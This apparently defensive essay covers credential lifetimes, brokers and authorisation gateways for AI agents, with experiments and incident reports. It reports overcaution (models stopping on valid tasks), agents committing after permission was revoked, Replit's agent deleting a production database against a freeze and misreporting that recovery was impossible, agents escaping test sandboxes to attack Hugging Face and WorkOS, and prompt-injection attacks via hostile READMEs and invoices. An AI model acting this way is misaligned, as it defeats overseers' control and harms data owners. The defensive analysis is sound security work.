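The publisher's permission can be equally narrow. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a grant that covers one exact action and ends when it is used, expires or is revoked. In each of 100 trials, the researchers made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they revoked a grant while a program was trying to use it, and every trial ended in one of the allowed states. Wu and colleagues work for a security company. Their small reference program handles only one kind of financial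 transfer, so the results show that the rules can work but not how they would perform in a real deployment.

### A token that nobody can revoke

Some services check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. If the agent held a code-host token of this kind and finishes with ten minutes left on it, stopping the sandbox isn't enough to close access, because a copy of the token may already exist outside it.

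The organisation then has to treat the lease as open until the token expires, with an allowance for clocks that disagree. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit of this kind for a temporary grant that one service issues and another accepts. If the grant lasts for a time τ and each clock is within ε of the correct time, then:

longest time from issue to use = τ + 2ε

The same allowance applies to the time remaining on the code-host token. If each clock could be five seconds off, the wait is ten minutes and ten seconds. Some services also accept tokens for a short grace period after they expire, which lengthens the wait.

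The scan, the clean tests and the review can take place during the delay, so only the release and the check that the service refuses the token have to wait. An administrator who can't wait could suspend the agent's account at the code host or lock the branch, which stops the token from changing the branch even though it is still valid. Releasing by digest during the ten minutes would ensure that users get what the reviewer approved, but a thief could still use the token on anything else it reaches.

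If a broker held the token and the agent never did, there is no need to wait for the token to expire before accepting the agent's work, because no untrusted code has a copy.

### Checking permission at the moment of the write

Santos-Grueiro's paper comes closest to testing this problem directly. He uses "commit-time authorisation" to mean that a lasting change is authorised only if the permission behind it is still valid when the change takes effect. In an early version of the paper, he divides this rule into four checks. For a merge, the checks are whether the approval is still current, whether the steps it depends on have finished, whether it names this exact commit, and whether anyone has cancelled the branch.

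His main controlled experiment used 54 artificial tasks involving browsers, software tools or several agents. He ran each task once normally and four times with a change meant to make the permission invalid, such as an expired approval or a cancelled branch. Before the last step, the model received the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 262 of the 270 runs reached the visible result the user wanted, but only 55 of those were authorised. In the other 207, the model committed even though the check had shown that the permission was no longer valid.

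These figures show how badly task success can mislead as a measure of security, but they come from a single weak model. Newer models stopped much more reliably. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went ahead in none of the 215 runs that the check had flagged, and GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in four. But they also stopped when they didn't need to. Sonnet completed only 22 of the 54 normal runs, and GPT-5.6 completed none because it would not proceed without rechecking the permission, which the experiment didn't allow.

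A second experiment was much more like promotion. Agents built with OpenHands, an open-source toolkit, fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested their changes and asked a release service to publish them. In some runs, the service withdrew permission without notifying the agent, which had already read the approval.

| What the release service checked | Published with permission | Published after permission ended |
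|---|---|---|
| Only that the branch had not changed | Not tested | 12 of 12 |
| The branch and the permission together | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The table covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other two models rarely got as far as publishing. As Santos-Grueiro says, the design should produce this result, since a service that doesn't check permission can't detect when it is missing. The more telling findings are that all the changes passed the tests, including the 12 unauthorised ones, and that none of the three models checked whether its permission was still valid before first trying to publish. When the service silently withdrew permission and then refused the production release, the agents followed their instructions and published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of 12 runs, so the refusal didn't waste the work.

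The service also has to check the permission as part of the write itself. Santos-Grueiro compared several defences on three small systems. A check just before the write still let through 9 of 12 unauthorised changes, including all three in which the permission disappeared between the check and the write. Checking the full permission as part of the write let none through and blocked none of the 12 authorised changes. In the coding experiment, the release service did this with a single Git transaction that succeeds only if both the permission and the branch are as expected.

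### SecureClaw's preview and commit

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies a similar rule to each outside action an agent takes. The agent keeps running, but it can only propose an action, and a trusted program called the executor carries it out. For example, if an agent has to send an invoice to an approver, it proposes sending the invoice and the executor sends it.

1. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference, such as INV_42, with a short summary.
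2. The agent proposes sending INV_42 to the approver. The gateway adds the caller's identity and the session, then writes the whole request in a fixed form.
3. The gateway computes a digest of that request, and a policy engine approves or refuses it.
4. The executor computes the digest again from the request it has received. If the digest matches a recent, unused approval, the executor fetches the invoice and sends it.

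The digest uses HMAC, the keyed function behind macaroons:

digest = HMAC(secret key, request in its fixed form)

The agent doesn't have the key. If it changes the recipient after approval, the digest no longer matches and the executor sends nothing.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench measure whether injected instructions lead to harmful actions. AgentLeak measures whether private data escapes through final answers, messages between agents or shared memory.

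| Measure | No defence | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 31.48% | 0.64% (4 of 629) |
| Agent Security Bench attacks that succeeded | 91.65% | 0% (0 of 2,000) |
| AgentLeak attack scenarios with a leak | 93.95% | 3.23% (16 of 496) |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 70.10% | 60.82% |

Faramesh, a rival system that checks only actions, also stopped every attack on Agent Security Bench, but data leaked in as many AgentLeak scenarios with Faramesh as with no defence. An organisation that controls an agent's writes therefore still has reason to scan its output for secrets.

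These comparisons used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Ma and Schmid repeated the Agent Security Bench test with five model versions, and again no attack succeeded, as one would hope from a defence that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. They also tried to get around the executor directly, with altered approvals, replayed requests and mixed-up sessions. It refused all 25 hostile attempts and accepted all four legitimate ones. The four AgentDojo attacks that succeeded used actions the policy allowed, but with the wrong recipient or object.

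The protection depends on the executor being the only route to the outside service and on the gateway recognising which data is sensitive. SecureClaw also reduces usefulness somewhat, as the last row of the table shows.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows and Codex cloud

GitHub has built part of the closing sequence into Agentic Workflows, its product for running AI agents inside its automation service, GitHub Actions. Everything in an Actions job can normally read the same credentials. Agentic Workflows puts the agent in its own container and keeps the keys for models and tools in other containers.

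The agent can read the repository but not write to it. To open a pull request, it calls a tool that only records the request. After the agent exits, ordinary software checks that the workflow's author allowed this kind of change, limits the number of changes and removes unwanted content. GitHub's *Security Architecture* then describes a job in which a second AI agent, also without write access, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If the second agent approves, separate jobs make the changes, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that opens pull requests, for instance, can write to the repository, while the one that creates issues can't.

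This design stops the agent before anything is written, and it publishes with credentials the agent never had. The AI check is its least certain part, because the checker reads material that an attacker may have influenced. However, an attacker who fools the checker gains only a pass, because the checker can't change anything itself. A more practical concern is that an organisation can use the whole system without anyone reading a change before it is merged, since GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists an experimental option to merge pull requests automatically once they satisfy the configured policy.

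Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent, closes some access much earlier. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a customer can store a value as a secret or as an environment variable. Only the set-up scripts receive secrets, for example to download private packages, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts. Environment variables stay for the whole task. Internet access is on during set-up and off by default while the agent works.

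A customer who stores a key as an environment variable therefore gives it to the agent. A set-up script can also undo the protection by saving a secret to a file. OpenAI suggests writing variables to a shell start-up file to pass them to the agent, and doing this with a secret would pass it on too. Codex keeps a copy of the container for up to twelve hours after set-up, and business customers share that copy among everyone with access to the environment, so the saved secret could reach later tasks and other people's agents.

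### Tasks that need live writes

Closing access early is difficult when an agent has to change something, look at the result and decide what to do next. A database migration, for example, may need to create a table before copying data into it. Some programs need a live credential just to run. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user explains that their program calls several language models, so it needs those models' API keys for as long as the container is running.

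A broker would suit that user, whose program needs the models' answers but not the keys. Many other live writes can go to a test copy of the service. Nobody else relies on the test copy, so writing to it isn't promotion, and the leases for those writes can close before the real change.

If the change has to reach the real service, the system can hold it back until the task is finished. *Semantic transactions*, a newsletter article, describes a research system called Cordon that does this. Cordon applies file changes to a temporary copy and puts outside effects, such as payments or messages, in a queue called an outbox. At the end, it checks the whole task, then either releases or discards everything. In the article's example, an agent reads an invoice containing a hidden instruction to transfer $340,000. The transfer waits in the outbox, and the final check traces it to the untrusted invoice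 and blocks it. A filter that checked one call at a time might have missed the connection between reading the invoice and making the payment.

An agent can't see the result of a change that hasn't been made yet. The consultancy SSW had this problem with GitHub's delayed writes, and its *chain agentic workflows together* advises putting dependent steps in separate workflows. GitHub now lets an agent queue one change to run only if another succeeds, which helps when the agent knows both changes in advance. An agent that has to read the first result before choosing its next step still needs a second workflow.

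Other tasks can make changes immediately and undo them if something goes wrong. Database designers call such a series of steps a saga. Each early step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ, so if step j fails, the system runs:

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

Compensation restores an equivalent state, not necessarily the original one. A refund returns a customer's money, but the customer still saw the charge. Undoing a change also requires a credential, so an organisation that closes an agent's leases needs a trusted program that can still compensate for the agent's changes.

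A saga may also have one step, the pivot, after which it can't be undone. Publishing a package is an example, because withdrawing it doesn't remove the copies people have already installed. For tasks that need live writes, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep narrow access during the reversible steps but require its leases to close before the pivot. If a task has several irreversible steps, each needs its own approval, as in SecureClaw.

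### The coding agent with access closed before merging

Suppose the coding agent has opened its pull request, and the developer's organisation wants to merge the fix and publish a new version of the package. The harness records the ID of the latest commit and stops the sandbox. The broker closes any remaining leases, waits for outstanding requests to finish and confirms that the code host refuses the old token.

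A fresh sandbox then checks out that commit. Trusted software scans the commit and its history for secrets and runs the tests against a stand-in for the staging API. It doesn't repeat the live staging tests, which already ran under their lease, because that would mean giving the agent's code access again. The colleague reviews the change and approves that commit ID. A merge job with its own credential merges the change only if the branch still points to that commit and the approval still stands. It checks both conditions as part of the write.

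If the hostile README led the agent to start the "diagnostic" program, the program stopped with the sandbox. If it had pushed an extra commit before then, the branch would no longer match the approved ID and the merge job would reject it. If the colleague asks for a correction, the broker opens a new lease, the corrected commit gets a new ID, and the earlier approval doesn't apply to it.

The attack in the other hostile README is more likely to succeed if the task contract had to let the agent edit the release script. The extra line is part of the commit, so the commit ID covers it. The scan finds no secret in it, the tests may never run it, and the colleague may overlook it. Once merged, the line runs on the build system, where it could read the token for the public registry, the fourth credential, which the agent was never supposed to have.

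The organisation can keep the registry token away from the extra line by splitting the release into two jobs. The first runs the release script and builds the package without any credentials. The second holds the token, runs no code from the repository and only uploads a package whose digest somebody has approved. The extra line could still put something harmful in the package, so the approver must first compare the package's contents with the source code.

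## Does a short lifetime make a held credential safe?

Brokers, subtask leases and closing sequences all require more work from an organisation than short-lived tokens do. If untrusted code can safely hold a token that lasts fifteen minutes, an organisation with coding agents could use those tokens alone. Supporters of short lifetimes argue that expiry limits the damage from any theft, including one that nobody notices. Critics reply that an automated attacker can finish before the token expires, and that a compromised agent can renew its credentials for as long as it runs.

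Both sides can cite an attack Microsoft described in November 2026, in which an AI agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked application secret and used it to sign in to Microsoft's cloud as that application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets manager. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Key Vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version, without human help, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*. That article is written in the voice of GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets.

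Most accounts attribute the attack to ARTEX, an open-source security-testing framework that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. Its operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* points out that Microsoft attributed this case to agentic tools in general and did not name ARTEX. The timing doesn't depend on which tool was used, but it comes from one observed case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses.

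### How much time a thief has left

Suppose a token lasts T minutes, a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment of that lifetime, and the thief then needs a minutes to do harm. The attack works if at least a minutes remain. When T is longer than a:

chance that enough time remains = (T − a) ÷ T

| Token lifetime | Attack takes 5 minutes | Attack takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 0% |
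| 15 minutes | 67% | 0% |
| 60 minutes | 92% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 99% | 98% |

The last column uses a case from Google's threat researchers, reported in Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in fifteen minutes. A fifteen-minute token would expire before that attack finished, but it would outlast the five-minute attack two times in three. To reduce that to one time in ten, the token would have to last only about five and a half minutes, and the minimum for AWS role sessions is fifteen.

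The table probably overstates how much short lifetimes help. Microsoft's five minutes included the search for a secret, whereas hostile code in an agent's sandbox may find a token in the first environment variable it reads. The code can also wait for a fresh token instead of attacking at a random moment. It then has the token's full lifetime to use, so the attack succeeds whenever T is longer than a.

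However, the calculation treats harm as all or nothing, and some harm builds up over time. The thief who used METR's key for three weeks spent roughly $1,200 an hour on average. At that rate, a key that expired after an hour would have limited the loss from one stolen copy to about $1,200, although a thief with a deadline might spend faster. Expiry protects less against someone who wants to copy or delete a database, because a few minutes may be enough.

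A thief can also use a short-lived token to create access that outlasts it. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in its attacks and "achieved privileged cloud persistence", meaning a way back in, "at many organizations in a brief time", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. GitGuardian advises companies that have replaced a leaked credential to look for new keys, accounts and permissions that an intruder created with the old one, since these remain after the original token expires. If a token can create users or read other secrets, its lifetime is a poor guide to how long the damage will last, so an organisation has to restrict those permissions as well.

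### A leaked secret and a live theft

If the developer had mistakenly published a fifteen-minute token instead of a client secret, the token would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it, even though the agent reached Key Vault in five minutes. A client secret is a password that an application uses to obtain access tokens. The five minutes began when the agent started searching, and the secret could have been on GitHub for much longer.

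GitGuardian's own experiment also doesn't show how soon after a leak an attacker will look at a particular repository. Its researchers gave an ARTEX agent a simulated repository containing nine credentials, some of them in old versions of files or on side branches. The agent had no dedicated tool for finding secrets. In every run in which it investigated, it found eight of the nine, and it began looking within 6 to 13 seconds even when the prompt had only asked about the repository's security in general. It recovered one key that the simulated history showed being deleted in the next commit, which is good evidence that deleting a published key doesn't make it safe. The model declined to use the credentials, so the experiment didn't measure harm.

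Expiry is very effective against old leaks. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. With a one-hour lifetime, none would have worked by then, even if nobody had noticed the leak.

Expiry would also disrupt attackers who collect keys for later. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon traced from 3 October to 5 November 2026. ARTEX agents took keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the pooled keys to pay for the model calls they needed to steal more. Amazon cautions that the attackers may not have breached every target named in the agents' records. Such a pool is useful only while its keys remain valid, so if they expired every hour, the agents would have to keep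 returning for new ones, as METR's thief would have.

### Other evidence on speed

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, on 13 November. According to International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*, the fastest intrusions went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours. *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, attributes that figure to Microsoft data. Microsoft had given the same figure for Storm-0940 on 21 October, so the alert probably doesn't independently confirm it.

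The three-hour figure can't be used in the formula above to show that a fifteen-minute token is safe, because it includes the time the attackers spent getting in. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that in one run, Storm-0940 tried common passwords against many Microsoft 365 accounts and recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. The lifetime of an agent's token doesn't affect whether attackers can guess a password, and the three-hour figure doesn't show how quickly the group acted once it had one that worked.

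The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, lasted much longer. KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026) describes how AI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their test environment and reached the open internet. They spent days working through Hugging Face's production systems, with no person choosing the targets or the next move. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own and dated the attack to 11–13 July.

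As KESQ's title suggests, logging in with credentials was central to the attack, but that doesn't show whether shorter lifetimes would have stopped it. An attack that lasts for days lasts longer than any one-hour token, so the agents would have needed either longer-lived credentials or a way to keep getting new ones. Shorter lifetimes might have interrupted them in the first case but would have made little difference in the second. Using the incident as evidence for either side would require knowing how long each credential lasted and how the agents replaced any that expired.

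In a smaller incident, a security researcher was testing models with ARTEX when an agent escaped its isolated environment and entered an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides software for developers. The application's interface accepted a predictable credential intended only for local development. Shortening the lifetime of every properly issued credential would not have kept the agent out.

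### When the compromised agent can renew

An agent that works for longer than its token lasts has to get another one, and hostile code running as the agent can often do the same.

Suppose the coding agent's run lasts R hours, and the hostile "diagnostic" program starts u hours into it. If the program copies one token and can't get another, the exposure lasts at most T, the lifetime of that token. If it can renew until the run ends, it can send out a final token just before the sandbox stops:

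longest exposure = (R − u) + T

For an eight-hour run compromised after one hour, the formula gives the second row below.

| What the hostile code can do | 60-minute tokens | 15-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one token, with no renewal | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Renew until the run ends | 8 hours | 7 hours 15 minutes |
| Renew, but only use tokens from the sandbox | 7 hours | 7 hours |

Shortening token lifetimes from 60 minutes to 15 cuts the longest exposure by three quarters if the tokens aren't renewed. With renewal, the reduction is about 9%, because the length of the run accounts for nearly all of the exposure.

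The developer can't solve this just by having the trusted harness request the tokens. If the harness puts each new token in a file for the tests to read, the diagnostic program can read the file too. A limit on renewals, such as the maximum Vault enforces on a lease, is also weaker than it looks if the agent still has an identity it can use to log in again and start a new lease. Renewal has to depend on something the agent can't produce by itself, such as the harness starting a new subtask in a fresh sandbox.

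If the program also copies the agent's identity certificate, the exposure can last longer after the sandbox stops. A SPIRE certificate lasts an hour by default, and in its last minute a thief can use it to get a token that lasts another fifteen minutes. A thief who copied the certificate just after it was issued could therefore have access for about an hour and a quarter after the run, unless the issuer withdraws the identity or makes each token expire with the certificate used to get it.

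The client secret in Microsoft's case presents the same problem in a simpler form. Anyone who has it can request a new access token whenever the last one expires, so giving the access tokens a shorter lifetime would barely have slowed the agent. One goal of Ganesan's design is therefore to keep any credential that can produce tokens out of the model's process.

### Tying the token to the sandbox

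With a sender-constrained token, such as one protected by DPoP, the exposure can end when the sandbox stops. This requires keeping the token's private key outside the sandbox in hardware that prevents copying, as in the last row of the table. Even then, a thief who collected signed proofs in advance could still use the token after the sandbox stops. A service can guard against this by issuing a fresh challenge for each proof. If it doesn't, a short token lifetime limits the damage.

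During the seven hours before the sandbox stops, code inside it can still ask for signatures. Ganesan's design is meant to narrow this gap by having a separate program hold the keys and sign only for processes descended from one that it launched. That would exclude malware running elsewhere on a developer's laptop, except on systems where the program can't reliably trace which process started which. But an install script that the agent runs is a descendant of the agent, so it would seem to pass.

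Ganesan's design limits the damage with a mandate, a statement signed by a person that lists which services and actions the agent may use and when the permission ends. Especially risky actions need that person's approval each time. Ganesan accepts that an attacker who controls what the agent reads can still misuse any service the mandate allows. He has not fully built the design, so nobody has tested how well these limits work together.

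### Many credentials hardly expire at all

The argument over whether a credential should last fifteen minutes or an hour can seem remote from current practice. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which a user creates for their own account. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which makes short-lived tokens much easier to provide. The analysis covered published software, so it doesn't show how many companies run each server or how often they replace the keys.

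GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* puts the 2021 count at 11 million. Leaked secrets for AI services rose 81% in 2025, to more than 1.2 million. Commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, which GitGuardian attributes more to how quickly developers now connect services than to any carelessness specific to the tool.

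These are counts of exposed secrets, and many no longer work. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117, or about 9%, were valid. This rate isn't comparable to the 64% survival rate for secrets from 2022, which covers only secrets GitGuardian already knew were valid. The 24,008 also include strings that may never have been live credentials.

The password manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40% of the developers let agents keep access to systems and secrets after a task ended, and that 47% said an agent had done something unintended after following instructions hidden in material it read. The article doesn't report how far the two groups overlap, but a developer in both has a good reason to prefer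 credentials that expire.

GitGuardian, which sells software that finds exposed secrets, and 1Password, which is building a credential broker for agents, both have a commercial interest in these results. Microsoft recommends replacing stored secrets with its managed identities and sells the cloud service that provides them. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but the companies chose what to count and how to present it. Ganesan took the MCP figures from someone else's analysis, so his independence is little evidence that they are reliable.

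If the figures are roughly right, many organisations would gain more by replacing permanent keys with one-hour tokens than by shortening one-hour tokens to fifteen minutes. With one-hour tokens, nearly every leaked credential that an attacker finds the next day has already expired. Shortening the lifetime to fifteen minutes mostly helps against an attacker who copies a token while the agent is working and then loses access to the sandbox. Google's researchers, who reported the fifteen-minute intrusion, still recommend short-lived credentials, along with least privilege, separation between systems and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

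That monitoring is more likely to work while attacks are noisy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", producing heavy traffic that defenders can spot. Google's researchers expect stealthier, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. Sign-ins with a stolen token also look valid, but the token stops working when it expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

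### Measuring what happens before expiry

The missing evidence is how quickly attackers use credentials they have copied from an agent's sandbox. Let F(s) be the share of thefts in which the attacker does harm within s minutes of copying a token. If thefts are equally likely at any moment and the attacker can't renew, then:

chance of harm before expiry = (1 ÷ T) × ∫₀ᵀ F(s) ds

If every attack takes five minutes, this gives the same answer as the earlier formula. Real attacks will vary in length, and we can't tell how much from a single case.

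Researchers could estimate F with decoy tokens that lead only to an imitation service. They would put tokens with random lifetimes into sandboxes, let agents handle the hostile packages and web pages now in circulation, and record when somebody first tried to use each token. Amazon has captured this kind of activity with imitation AI services. It learned about the pool of stolen keys from requests to those services, which contained records from the attackers' agents.

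The service would also have to record attempts to use a token after it expired. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell a stolen token that expired before the attacker tried it from one that nobody stole. They would also need to record whether the hostile code returned for a new token, and whether the attacker tried to use the first one to create another credential. If most attackers did either, a shorter lifetime would add little protection, even if F showed they were slow.

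## Does a broker prevent misuse as well as theft?

When a broker holds a token, hostile code in the sandbox can't copy it, even if the token is long-lived. But the broker still carries out any request its policy allows, whether the request came from the developer, the model or instructions in a stranger's README.

One of the tests in the coding example checks a feature of the staging API that emails a list of orders. The staging database began as a copy of the real one, so the orders include real customers' names and addresses. The test sends this request:

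```
POST /reports
{"orders": "test-run-41", "send_to": "qa@example.com"}
```

An agent following a hostile README could send this one:

```
POST /reports
{"orders": "all", "send_to": "stranger@example.net"}
```

Both requests have the same host, method, path and token. A broker that checks only those will add the token to both, and the second will email every customer's details to a stranger. The token never leaves the broker, but the broker has become a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler, using the organisation's token with an address that an attacker chose.

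### Two failures without a stolen credential

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent that the code was frozen, and SFist (2025) reports that it also had a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. On the ninth day it ran a database command that erased live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, according to UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build*. The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data. That was wrong, as Lemkin said in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

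This was an accident, with no attacker steering the agent. A broker would not have prevented it if its policy allowed the agent to change the production database. According to the slides, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had working credentials. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) lists the company's fixes as automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases is the most reliable of these because it works even when the model ignores an instruction.

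In the second failure, an agent does exactly what someone asks. On 9 September 2026 Noma Security, which sells security software for AI, described what it calls workflow identity hijacking. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* gives the example of an attacker who writes to an organisation's public support address and asks for information from the finance director's latest email. An AI workflow reads the message, finds the information using its own access, and sends it back. The workflow never checks whether the sender may see the answer, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or hide an instruction.

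Noma reported a risk of this kind in a Google product that IT Brew calls Google Workflows. According to Noma, Google acknowledged the report and confirmed a fix, but IT Brew doesn't describe what the fix changed. Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, distinguishes the risk from prompt injection because the request is valid and the problem is whose authority the workflow uses. In *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026), Bradley Smith of BeyondTrust calls it a confused deputy problem, and Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio points out that a filter looking for malicious text would find none. Both companies sell security products, but the diagnosis follows from how the workflow operates.

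### Limits on hosts, methods and arguments

The simplest defense against misuse is to limit which hosts the broker will contact and which methods it will use. A broker that connected development agents only to development databases would have prevented the Replit deletion. These limits are easy to add, and they block hosts and methods that a task doesn't need. They can't distinguish between the two report requests, because both use the same host and method, which the task needs.

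To tell them apart, the broker has to check the arguments. It could require "send_to" to be the testers' address and "orders" to name a test run. Requiring only that "send_to" contain an email address would not help, since the stranger has one. The UT Austin slides illustrate this with an agent that publishes students' grades. They list separate checks for whether the request has the right fields, whether the course and students exist, and whether the agent may publish grades at all. A request can pass the first two checks and still be forbidden.

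CapSeal can check arguments in this way. Such rules work best when somebody can list the acceptable values in advance, as with the testers' address, which rarely changes. A company's suppliers change more often, so a rule that lets an agent pay only known suppliers will block payment of the first invoice from a new one.

### Using the requester's permissions

Applying the same argument rules to everyone would not have solved Noma's problem, because the finance director is allowed to ask for that email and the stranger is not. The workflow needs to use the permissions of whoever made the request.

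Mistral AI's *On-behalf-of workflows* describes a platform that records who started a workflow and gives the workflow short-lived credentials that represent that user. Globus, a service that researchers use to automate data handling, also runs each step as the person who started the flow by default. The flow's author can instead run a step under the flow's own identity, so that the flow can give people limited access to something they couldn't reach themselves.

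A support inbox needs some access of that kind, because customers have no account on the company's order system but expect answers about their orders. Levi suggests having the workflow check the sender's address and drop any email from outside the organisation. That suits an internal assistant, but it would block customers from a public support inbox. Senders can also forge an address unless the mail system verifies it. A better rule for a public inbox would let the workflow read only the orders of a customer who has proved their identity.

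An agent with a trusted identity can also pass on an untrusted request. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) describes how researchers used a public bug report to make one agent post a command that started a second, more powerful agent. The second agent's workflow accepted the command because the first agent's account was a trusted collaborator.

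### aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that allows or blocks each of an agent's tool calls after checking both the requester and the call's arguments. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite the rules.

1. Each user has a secret key, and the user's software signs every message sent to the agent. The signature uses HMAC, as macaroons do:

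   signature = HMAC(user's key, [user ID, session ID, hash of the message, single-use number, time])

2. The gateway checks the signature. It rejects a message whose time is off by more than 300 seconds or whose single-use number has appeared before. The first user to send a verified message in a session is the only one who may use that session.
3. When the agent calls a tool, it includes the ID of the latest verified message. The gateway looks up who sent that message and whether their role may use the tool.
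4. It then checks file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of any write, and applies limits on how often the agent may use the tool.
5. If the call passes, the gateway can add a stored secret and forward it.

An attacker can write "the owner has approved this" anywhere the agent will read it, but the claim doesn't affect the gateway, which takes the role from the signed message.

Kodathala took the attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate agents that had email, chat, files and a command shell. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios, each of which offered the model a set of dangerous tools. Each scenario was run five times and counted as an attempt if the model made the dangerous call at least once.

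| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Model and scenario pairs with an attempt | 44 of 116 |
| Pairs in which an attempt got past aiAuthZ | 0 of 44 |
| Scenarios that a content classifier flagged as unsafe | 4 of 8 |
| Incidents blocked by aiAuthZ's full rules | 9 of 9 |
| Incidents blocked by argument rules alone | 4 of 9 |

The number of attempts is useful evidence that organisations can't rely on models to refuse. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the set, refused only half. The zero in the second row is less impressive because the gateway was bound to refuse. The rules reserved the dangerous tools for owners, and Kodathala told the gateway that the caller was not the owner. Kodathala acknowledges this and says the gateway's value is that it produces the same outcome with every model.

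The classifier missed half the attacks because they were ordinary requests from people who had no right to make them. The comparison is good evidence that filtering harmful text doesn't replace checking permission. It doesn't show which method is better, because the gateway had the information that decided each case, while the classifier's job was to judge the text.

The last two rows come from nine incidents in the study that Kodathala considered preventable by rules of this kind. Without a check on the requester, the argument rules missed five incidents in which somebody posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner needs. A rule that doesn't check who is asking has to allow the tool for both the owner and the impostor or block it for both. Kodathala reimplemented the simpler rules for this test, so it measures what each component of aiAuthZ adds and doesn't show how competing products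 would perform.

A further test used AgentDojo's simulated bank, with 20 combinations of a user's task and an injected instruction for each of two models. No attack succeeded even without a defence, so aiAuthZ could not lower the success rate. It still blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, such as payments and password changes. The rule against paying unknown recipients blocked these calls, as the injected text was acting through the legitimate user's own session. The same rule blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% with both models.

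The hostile README also works through the legitimate user's session. The developer's signed message is the latest one, so aiAuthZ would treat the agent's requests as the developer's, and only the rules on arguments and frequency would limit the damage. aiAuthZ also can't determine whether several harmless calls add up to something harmful. Nor can it determine whether an owner's permitted action is wise, so Kodathala leaves destructive commands from owners out of scope. Finally, it can't check calls that bypass it. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

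### Rules on where data may go

Other rules depend on what a request contains and who will receive it. For the report, such a rule might forbid sending customer data outside the company. It would block the second request no matter who made it, and nobody would have to list every harmless recipient.

Google has put rules like this into Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office tasks. At first Studio could only help with tasks, such as drafting an email, but in August Google (2026) announced that it was adding controls for flows that act on their own. According to Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, the rules allow a step, block it or require confirmation, depending on the data the flow has used and who will see the result. An administrator can also stop the model from drawing on files with a label such as "Financial".

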